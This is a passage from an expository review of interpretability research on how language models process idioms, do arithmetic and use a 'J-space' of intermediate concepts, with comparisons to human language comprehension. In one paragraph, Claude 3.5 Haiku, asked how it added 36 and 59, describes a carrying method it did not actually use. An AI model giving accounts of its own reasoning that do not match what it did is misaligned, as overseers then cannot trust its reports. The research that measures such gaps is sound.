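These "Idiom Heads" seem to store particular pairings of words, much like the link between "sap" and "iens" in GPT-2, rather than detect idioms in general. Gomes measured how well the query from an idiom's last word matched the keys from its own verb and the verbs of other idioms. In head 0 of layer 2, "bucket" matched "kicked" with a score of 72, compared with 50 for "hit", 22 for "faced" and 10 for "missed". "Boat" matched "missed" with 70, but scored 18 or less with the other three verbs. The match is loose, however, since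 "buckets" and "pail" scored an average of 66 with "kicked".

Earlier words can also affect how strongly a later head makes these connections, an effect Gomes calls "augmented reception". Changing "the" to "a" or "this" in "kicked the bucket" alters the query that the head computes at "bucket" and compares with "kicked". A head in layer 1 or 2 can therefore respond to the whole phrase, even though it directly compares only two words.

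Both studies found that a small number of early attention heads help retrieve figurative meanings. The heads can't be matched across the models, because the models have different weights and numbers of heads. Gomes did not track the literal reading separately and left out the processing within single positions, including MLP layers, so the results can't confirm that early layers suppress the literal meaning. The results also don't cover the two pathways after the idiom, because the test sentences end with it.

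### How far the idiom results reach

The main idiom experiments used models with 1 and 2 billion weights, and the largest model in the checks had 8 billion. Larger models might store more idioms, use the context better or spread the computation over more components. Both studies used only English, and Gomes chose the thresholds for each circuit partly by judgement.

The model-written paraphrases are sometimes poor. The literal version of "bend over backwards" was "arch spine backwards", and the literal version of "let him off the hook" was "removed him from fishing tackle". An awkward paraphrase can change the next word for reasons unrelated to literal meaning. The resulting word lists also contain words that hardly distinguish the readings and add noise to the scores, such as "one", "two" and "very" in the figurative list for "out in left field".

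Studying competition between literal and idiomatic readings required idioms with plausible literal readings, but this choice probably makes the competition look stronger than it is for idioms in general. Many idioms describe situations that almost never happen literally, and a model may give their literal readings little weight. The sentence template could also matter, since "because" introduces a reason and may prompt the model to settle on one reading in a way that "yesterday" would not.

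### How people understand idioms

Psychologists have long disagreed about when people retrieve an idiom's stored meaning. Bobrow and Bell proposed in 1973 that people first try to understand the phrase literally and consult a mental list of idioms if that fails. Gibbs instead proposed direct access, in which people can retrieve the figurative meaning without first working out the literal one. *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation* (Gibbs, 1980) reports experiments in which people understood the usual, idiomatic use of an expression in a conversation faster than its literal use. They also tended to consider the idiomatic meaning first when the expression was used literally.

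Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, found that people recognised idioms as acceptable English phrases faster than matched ordinary phrases. They took this to support the view that people store an idiom as they store a word. Libben and Titone (2008), in *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing*, put Bobrow and Bell's theory in the same class, because both theories treat idioms as long words. The two differ over timing, since in Swinney and Cutler's theory people can retrieve the stored meaning while still working out the literal one.

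In another account, Cacciari and Tabossi (1988) proposed that people process an idiom's words in the ordinary way until they have read or heard enough to recognise the phrase, and that the figurative meaning becomes available only then. For a predictable idiom, this can happen before the last word.

The results from Oh and colleagues don't fit a strict version of the literal-first account. The model retrieves the figurative meaning in its earliest layers, even after a literal context, where the literal reading would have been enough. This resembles the direct-access account and Gibbs's finding that people consider an idiom's figurative meaning first even when the idiom is used literally. But both readings survive up to the final prediction, which is closer to Swinney and Cutler's account.

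Gomes's results partly resemble recognition partway through a phrase, because the model does little idiom-specific processing until it reaches a word that identifies the idiom. In Gomes's short examples, this is usually the last word. Haviv and colleagues used longer idioms, and a model that predicts "molehill" after "make a mountain out of a" has recognised the wording by the second-to-last word. Neither study measured whether the model has also retrieved the meaning by then.

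These comparisons concern the order of operations, not their speed. Accounts of how people understand idioms predict timing, which psychologists test with reaction times, but a transformer's layers do not correspond to fixed numbers of milliseconds. A person hears or reads "kick" first and may begin to interpret it before "bucket" arrives, whereas a model processes all the words in a prompt together, so layer 1 runs on "kick" and "bucket" at the same time. The model also runs every layer even if an early one has already retrieved the meaning, so early retrieval doesn't produce a faster response.

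Word position is a better basis than layer for comparing models with people. Researchers could stop the model after each word of an idiom to find where the figurative reading first affects its predictions, then test people at the same points. Brain recordings, which track responses to each word over time, could show whether people retrieve the meaning at the same word as the model.

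## Arithmetic from stored number facts

A language model can store the meaning of each idiom separately because a language has a limited number of idioms, but storing every sum would take far more room. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a million if the numbers go up to 999. A model that can combine stored facts needs far fewer of them. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table of 100 entries gives that digit for numbers of any length.

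### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, with the same method they had applied to how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. To see what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. These labels are approximate, so they don't add up exactly. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that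 ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gives.

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed parts of each path. Suppressing the rough features for either number weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, so the estimate alone only approximates the answer.

The model has a stored association that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which many people also know by heart. The model can reuse this association in texts that don't look like sums. For example, the same feature is active when the model predicts the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that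 end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to find the last digit. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate value in a longer calculation.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The first step resembles the last-digit path, but the model had used an estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. If so, its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

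### Neurons that respond to patterns of numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar mixture of partial rules in four open models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. These models treat each number up to some limit as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. In Llama 3 8B, activation patching showed that a few attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer, which a probe could not read reliably before layer 16. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get the right answers.

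Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Neurons that respond to both numbers often raise the answer's score directly, while those that respond to one number often pass information to later layers.

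No single neuron has to identify the answer. Suppose four neurons each add one point to the scores of the numbers that fit their pattern:

- numbers from 150 to 180
- numbers from 140 to 160
- even numbers
- numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5

The answer to 226 − 68 is 158, which gets all four points. No other number gets more than three.

To test whether the model works this way, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the matching problems, presumably because neurons for other patterns also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the patterns that fit a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for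 patterns that didn't fit.

The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer. Pythia already used the same kind of mechanism at its earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. At every checkpoint, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

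Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. However, the researchers defined the patterns themselves, and they note that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently. Transformers trained only on arithmetic can also learn more orderly methods. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mainly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied addition circuits for both addition and subtraction.

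### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers, not from what individual neurons do. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the vector for a number a is close to a point on a generalised helix, a line that coils like a spring:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

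The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 fall on the same point because they have the same last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The matrix C converts these nine values into a vector in the residual stream.

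With this representation, a model can add numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle for T = 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm and first described it in small transformers trained on a similar task.

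To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced the vector for the first number with the helix version of a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the answer for the new number by 7.21 points. Inserting the model's real vector for that number raised it by 8.34, so the helix's nine values reproduce most of the real vector's effect. Attention heads, mainly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

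How the MLP layers build that helix is still unclear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but could not isolate this step in the model. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size, so models may represent numbers in other ways too.

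### Do these accounts conflict?

The accounts largely describe the same process at different levels. The helix describes how vectors hold numbers, while the patterns describe what individual neurons respond to. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the input to GPT-J's important neurons with waves of the same periods as the helix, which preserved about 75% of the accuracy those neurons gave. A neuron active at the peak of a wave with period 10 would look like a detector for sums with a particular last digit, and one active at the peak of a wave with period 100 would look like a detector for a range of sums.

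The two paths in Claude are also consistent with this account, since one handles the answer's size and the other handles its last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had reported a similar division, in which slowly repeating components give the approximate size of the answer and quickly repeating ones determine properties such as whether it is even. It attributed the first role mainly to MLP layers and the second mainly to attention. In GPT-J, by contrast, MLP layers perform most of the addition.

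Kantamneni and Tegmark think the process amounts to an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as one part of a larger collection of rules. Claude has some features for numbers that start with particular digits, which the waves don't describe well, and this favours Nikankin and colleagues' view. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%, but their errors don't show which view is correct, because they could come from either weak rules or an imprecise rotation. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic.

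### Removing weights that few texts use

Another way to test whether arithmetic depends on memory is to remove the weights that hold memorised text and see whether arithmetic gets worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

They ranked parts of the weights by *loss curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when the weights change in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage, small changes in some directions will ruin its predictions for that passage, so the curvature in those directions is high. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts should put memorised material near the bottom of the ranking. For example, a direction with a curvature of 20 for one text and zero for 99 others has an average of 0.2, so it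 ranks below a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 100.

To estimate these averages, the researchers ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each MLP weight matrix W, they found the main directions v(j) of the activations going in, with strengths μ(j), and the main directions u(i) of the error signals at its output, with strengths λ(i). They then wrote the matrix as a sum of outer products and estimated the curvature of each one:

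W = Σ C(i,j) u(i) v(j)ᵀ, with curvature(i,j) ≈ λ(i) μ(j)

They kept the highest-curvature terms until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They did this to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. Chen and colleagues had also trimmed MLP weights, but ranked the terms by size.

The original model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and the edited one completed 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose their settings, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Predictions of ordinary text got somewhat worse. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

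| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Trivia, with a relevant article in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

Accuracy on the CEOs of companies, one of the least frequent relations in the test, fell by 78%, but it hardly changed for frequent relations, such as a country's largest city.

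### Why arithmetic suffers and logic does not

In one school problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model. It correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model could still plan the solution but failed at the last calculation. Other answers changed more than this one, but the exam results show a similar contrast. Accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

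Merullo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or precise calculation may require narrowly used weights. They say their results can't distinguish the two. Stored number facts would fit either explanation. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 holds a memorised rule, but the rule is irrelevant to most texts, so the neuron's weights would probably have low average curvature. The location of the edit is also consistent with stored number facts. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that respond to number patterns are in the second half of the network. If OLMo is similar, the edited layers, 23 to 25 of 32, are among those that turn these patterns into an answer.

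But the edit could damage the Clock algorithm in the same way. Although every sum would use the weights that rotate numbers, sums make up only a small part of ordinary text, so these weights could also rank low. The drop in arithmetic performance is therefore evidence that arithmetic uses specialised weights, but not that those weights store number facts.

The logical tasks probably survive because the prompt supplies the information they need, and because words like "and" and "not" are common in all kinds of text. They may also tolerate more damage because a true-or-false expression has only one wrong answer, while a correct sum has to score higher than many similar numbers, so a small loss of precision can change the result.

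Because OLMo's training text is public, researchers could test this more directly by comparing how the edit affects sums that appear often in that text and sums that rarely or never do. If the edit removes memorised sums, it should affect the two groups differently, as it does with frequent and rare facts. If it damages a general method of adding, frequency should matter much less.

### Memory or computation?

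For 36 + 59, the answer depends on which part of the process one is describing. Going from 6 and 9 to a final 5 is a lookup. Combining that digit with an estimate of the size is compositional, although it isn't a chain like the ones for "froid" or Austin. The model computes two intermediate values in parallel and then joins them:

answer = h(size(x), last digit(x))

The bag of heuristics is a looser kind of composition. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has already used both numbers, and it adds to the scores of possible answers, much as "Colosseum" and "country of" each raise the score of "Italy". Its output is more like a rough answer that other neurons make more precise than an intermediate value for another operation to use.

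Loss curvature measures how widely the model uses a set of weights, which often but not always corresponds to memorisation. For example, a country's largest city is a stored fact, but the model could still recall it after the edit that ruined much of its arithmetic.

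## Flexible and automatic processing in the middle layers

A model that can use one intermediate value in many ways presumably keeps it in a form that many of its components can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such a form in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which specialised systems work separately and share a small amount of information through a common workspace. They argue that Claude has a comparable set of representations, and that it needs them for flexible tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, but not for automatic ones, such as continuing a text in the same language.

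### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores the changes that later layers make to a vector, while the *Jacobian lens* estimates them. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. For each layer l, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one token position, t, alters the final residual stream at that position and at every later one, t′. They then averaged the results:

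J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and 1,000 texts

To read a vector h(l), they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it came from the end of the network:

lens(h(l)) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

Here U is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual normalisation. Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0). If the output matrix maps (0, 1) to "spider" and (1, 0) to "chair", the logit lens will wrongly decode the middle vector as "chair". If the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), J(l) will do the same, and the Jacobian lens will decode the vector as "spider".

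The average matters because a vector's effect depends on the text. In a question about a spider's legs, for example, changing the vector for "spider" may mostly affect the score of "8". Averaging over many texts tends to cancel out these specific effects, leaving the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians, but for one relation at a time.

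On all six sets of prompts with known middle values, the Jacobian lens found the value more reliably than the logit lens. The advantage was modest for chained facts and larger for translation and arithmetic. For one prompt with the middle value "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. Before 58% of the network's depth, the logit lens gave only unrelated words and fragments. Some tasks that Khandelwal and Pavlick classed as direct might therefore have a readable middle value.

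### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could probably produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of weighted sums of only a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Any activation then splits into a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder.

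The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The lens shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next token. The J-space seems to hold intermediate results in the layers between about 38 and 92.

Within this range, an MLP layer also amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, while it amplifies the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. The extra amplification would help many later components read the same content.

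### Swapping the middle value

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the swap is

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudo-inverse of V, gives the vector's two coordinates, c, and σ swaps them. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" becomes one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

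Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8 before the swap and 6 after it. Another prompt, written in Chinese, was a request for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the middle values made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has found the number of legs. If the swaps had worked because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should have worked at the same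 depth.

The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. They built a representation of each middle value, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracting the average for all the middle values. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of this representation's variance. In 90 two-step prompts, swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they swapped the remainder but held the middle value's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers writing the new middle value back into the J-space.

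The gap between 10–15% of the variance and 61% of the answers is less striking than it looks, because an average over prompts about China includes everything those prompts have in common, much of which the model doesn't need to answer the question. The drop from 28% to 6% is better evidence because it shows what happens when the new concept can't re-enter the J-space.

### One concept in several questions

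To test reuse, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in several questions about France, replacing "France" with "China". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. This is hard to explain if the model stores a separate link from France to each answer.

The full experiment had four types of concept, with four questions for each type and 12 swaps per question. The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Success varied widely by type of concept. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Months fell in between, and swaps of animals rarely worked.

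The swap tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the words "two" or "three". The evidence for a shared, reusable representation is therefore strong for countries but doesn't yet extend to concepts in general.

### A sum with two intermediate results

Larger numbers appear in the J-space when the model has to calculate with them. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 ranked first in the lens output around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The sequential account of chained facts would predict this order.

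To check that these were the layers where the model used each number, Gurnee and colleagues added a vector at one layer, meant to replace the number with another. Replacing 21 changed the answer only when done around layer 71, and replacing 42 only around layer 79. The readings and interventions agree, which is better evidence of order than the average layers in the work on layer-order inversion, but this evidence comes from a single type of sum.

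Swapping numbers inside Sonnet 4.5 shows that how the model uses a number depends on its place in the calculation. Replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 did the same for 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The lens also showed "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). The model had apparently combined "times" and "2" into a single operation.

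Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result enters. A stored number fact or a rotation on a helix could produce the 21, which the model could then use in an explicit chain of steps.

### The same information in different tasks

Gurnee and colleagues looked for tasks that use the same information without depending on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language. It also changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, and from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello".

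When asked to continue the passage, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish, although the swap should have made the two languages look the same. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model used it.

The swap in this experiment changed only the question, so the model could still have read "Spanish" from the J-space at the passage's tokens when it continued the text. A second experiment made the swap at every position. Its passages had lines of similar length, and the model had to continue the text, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number.

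To break a line in the right place as it continues the text, the model has to track the line's length. It broke the line correctly, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length of a 46-character line, numbers appeared at 20 positions. They appeared at even more positions when it was asked for the first letter of the length, although it never had to write a number. Swapping the model's representations of the forties for those of the sixties changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but didn't move the line break. The pattern was the same across 11 passages.

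The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because swapping numbers that are barely present changes almost nothing. More importantly, the numbers were present when the model had to report the length or work with it, but not when it only had to break the line. The model evidently tracks length in some other form and converts it to a number when a question requires one.

Another experiment compared saying a word with avoiding it. In one example, the researchers gave the model a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake in the second. Across 63 such items, the model needed the early representation of the concept to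 avoid the word but not to say it.

### What survives without the J-space

In the broadest test, the researchers suppressed the J-space regardless of its contents. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active directions from the residual stream. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect intermediate results rather than the answer itself. Doing this over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

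At most positions in a sample of documents like those in the training data, the model's predictions changed far less than on the two-step questions. Where they did change, the model had usually needed to infer something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. It still wrote a plausible continuation, but one that did not reflect the inference.

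Gurnee and colleagues also ran 14 tasks. Twelve of them fall into two groups:

| Little or no loss, even with the heaviest suppression | Score falls well below that of the smaller, undamaged Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Two-step factual questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
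| Classifying the sentiment of a text | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | Summarising |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, GSM8K, with and without written steps. The suppression reduced performance much less when the model could write out the steps. The researchers attribute this to the written text holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

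### Is the dividing line flexibility?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and copy without the J-space, but can't use it to build an abstract description of the context and generate something from it. However, every task in the table's left column has the model choose among a few options, make a simple judgement or find the answer in the text, while every task in the right column requires it to produce the answer itself. A model can still choose correctly among four options after damage that would ruin an open answer. This problem also affects the results of Merullo and colleagues.

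Trivia is the clearest problem. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet the score on TriviaQA, which tests recall from memory, collapsed. Some trivia questions describe their subject without naming it, so answering them may involve a hidden step, but that would need checking question by question.

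The targeted experiments are less open to this objection. Naming France and avoiding it both require a one-word answer, and continuing a passage in Spanish requires the model to produce a lot of text. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence for two kinds of processing than the 14 tasks are.

The word "automatic" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. An independent measure of automaticity, such as how often a task occurs in the training text, would make the claim testable.

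The distinction between flexible and automatic processing also differs from the one between reasoning and memory. Hong and colleagues (2025) claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it reasons or relies on memorised material. That direction would affect the whole process, whereas directions in the J-space represent particular contents, such as "spider" or "Spanish". The two ideas are compatible, because the proposed direction could affect how much content enters the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what controls that. But suppressing the J-space impaired trivia recall and did not impair picking the odd one out, which requires comparison, so it can't simply have shifted the model from reasoning to memory. Researchers could test for a connection by shifting a model's activations along the proposed direction and checking whether intermediate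 values appear in the J-space or vanish from it.

### The comparison with the brain's workspace

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. They see close functional parallels between Claude and the brain. In both, a small share of the information is available to many processes, while routine work goes on without it. They single out the line-length experiment as a neat example of how information used automatically can become generally available on demand.

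Their main doubt concerned how information gets in. In people, entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing. A stimulus at the threshold of perception either triggers a sudden, widespread response or fades away. After their first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added a test with sentences in which they replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

As α rose from 0 to 1, the vectors in early layers shifted gradually from country B to country A. From about layer 38 onward, they stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. The J-space part switched slightly more sharply than the rest of the activation, but the rest also switched, so the result doesn't show that a sharp transition is unique to the J-space.

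Capacity is harder to compare. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. About 25 directions are typically active in the model at once, but many of them stand for related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across all the layers, and only one or two in a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache think the system has limited capacity, but that it is unclear whether its limits resemble those in people. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence. The answer appeared near the top of the lens in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits.

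The largest difference is recurrence. Brain areas can send signals back and forth to sustain a thought for as long as necessary. A transformer can't do this within one forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers may partly substitute for recurrence, as in the sum with intermediate results 21 and 42.

### Limits of the lens and evidence from other models

The lens has a direction only for single-token concepts, so for "photosynthesis" it can show no more than "phot". An experimental extension also handles longer words by averaging the model's activations just before it would output a given word. Using this method to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the original lens could not do. But the extension sometimes shows the final answer too early, as some other lenses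 do.

The lens's list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. It might include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that eight is the number of legs. This is a serious gap for an account of composition, since "the mother of the singer" and "the singer of the mother" contain the same concepts but relate them differently.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the J-space is empty in the first third of the network or the lens fails there. Work by Biran and colleagues gives some reason to suspect the lens. In LLaMA 2 13B, they could decode the bridge entity about a fifth of the way through the network, on average. They used a different model and method, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but it remains unclear whether early recall of facts takes place before the J-space forms or in a part of it that the lens can't read.

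The main experiments used commercial models whose weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat them directly. Anthropic has released code for the method, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on one open model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

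## Retrieval and integration in human language comprehension

To understand a sentence, a reader has to retrieve the meaning of each word from memory and integrate it with the words before it. Much of the evidence about how people do this comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. Researchers average the recordings from many sentences, starting from the moment a particular word appears, to get a wave with characteristic peaks. The *N400* is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, and the *P600* is a positive voltage that peaks at about 600 milliseconds.

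The N400 and P600 once seemed to have separate causes, as Brouwer and Hoeks (2013) explain in *A time and place for language comprehension*. "He spread his warm bread with socks" produces a larger N400 than the same sentence with "butter", and "The spoilt child throw" produces a larger P600 than "The spoilt child throws". Researchers therefore thought that the N400 reflected the effort of fitting a word's meaning into the sentence, and that the P600 reflected the repair of the sentence's grammar.

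In 2004, Hoeks and colleagues reported a result that didn't fit this view. They used Dutch sentences such as "the javelin has the athletes thrown" (translated word for word), which is grammatical but means that the javelin threw the athletes. The word "thrown" produced a larger P600 there than in "the javelin was by the athletes thrown", but the N400 was no different. On this view, the absurd meaning should have produced a larger N400.

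### Retrieval followed by integration

Retrieval-integration theory, which Harm Brouwer and colleagues proposed in 2012, explains the javelin sentence by reinterpreting the N400 and P600. On this theory, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory, which is easier when the context has brought related ideas to mind. "Javelin" and "athletes" suggest throwing in both sentences, so "thrown" is equally easy to retrieve. The P600 reflects the effort of updating the interpretation, which is greater when the result makes no sense.

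The same theory covers the older examples. Nothing about warm bread helps a reader retrieve "socks", and "throw" is hard to integrate after "the spoilt child". Readers retrieve and integrate every word, so the same explanation of the P600 applies to both grammatical errors and absurd meanings.

Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues (2021), in *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension*, write the two steps as functions:

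retrieve(word form, context) = word meaning

integrate(word meaning, context) = updated interpretation

This has the form g(f(x)), with the word's meaning as the intermediate value. They built a small neural network with one layer for retrieval and another for integration, and estimated each response from how much its layer changes between one word and the next:

N400(t) = 1 − cos(retrieval(t), retrieval(t−1))

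P600(t) = 1 − cos(integration(t), integration(t−1))

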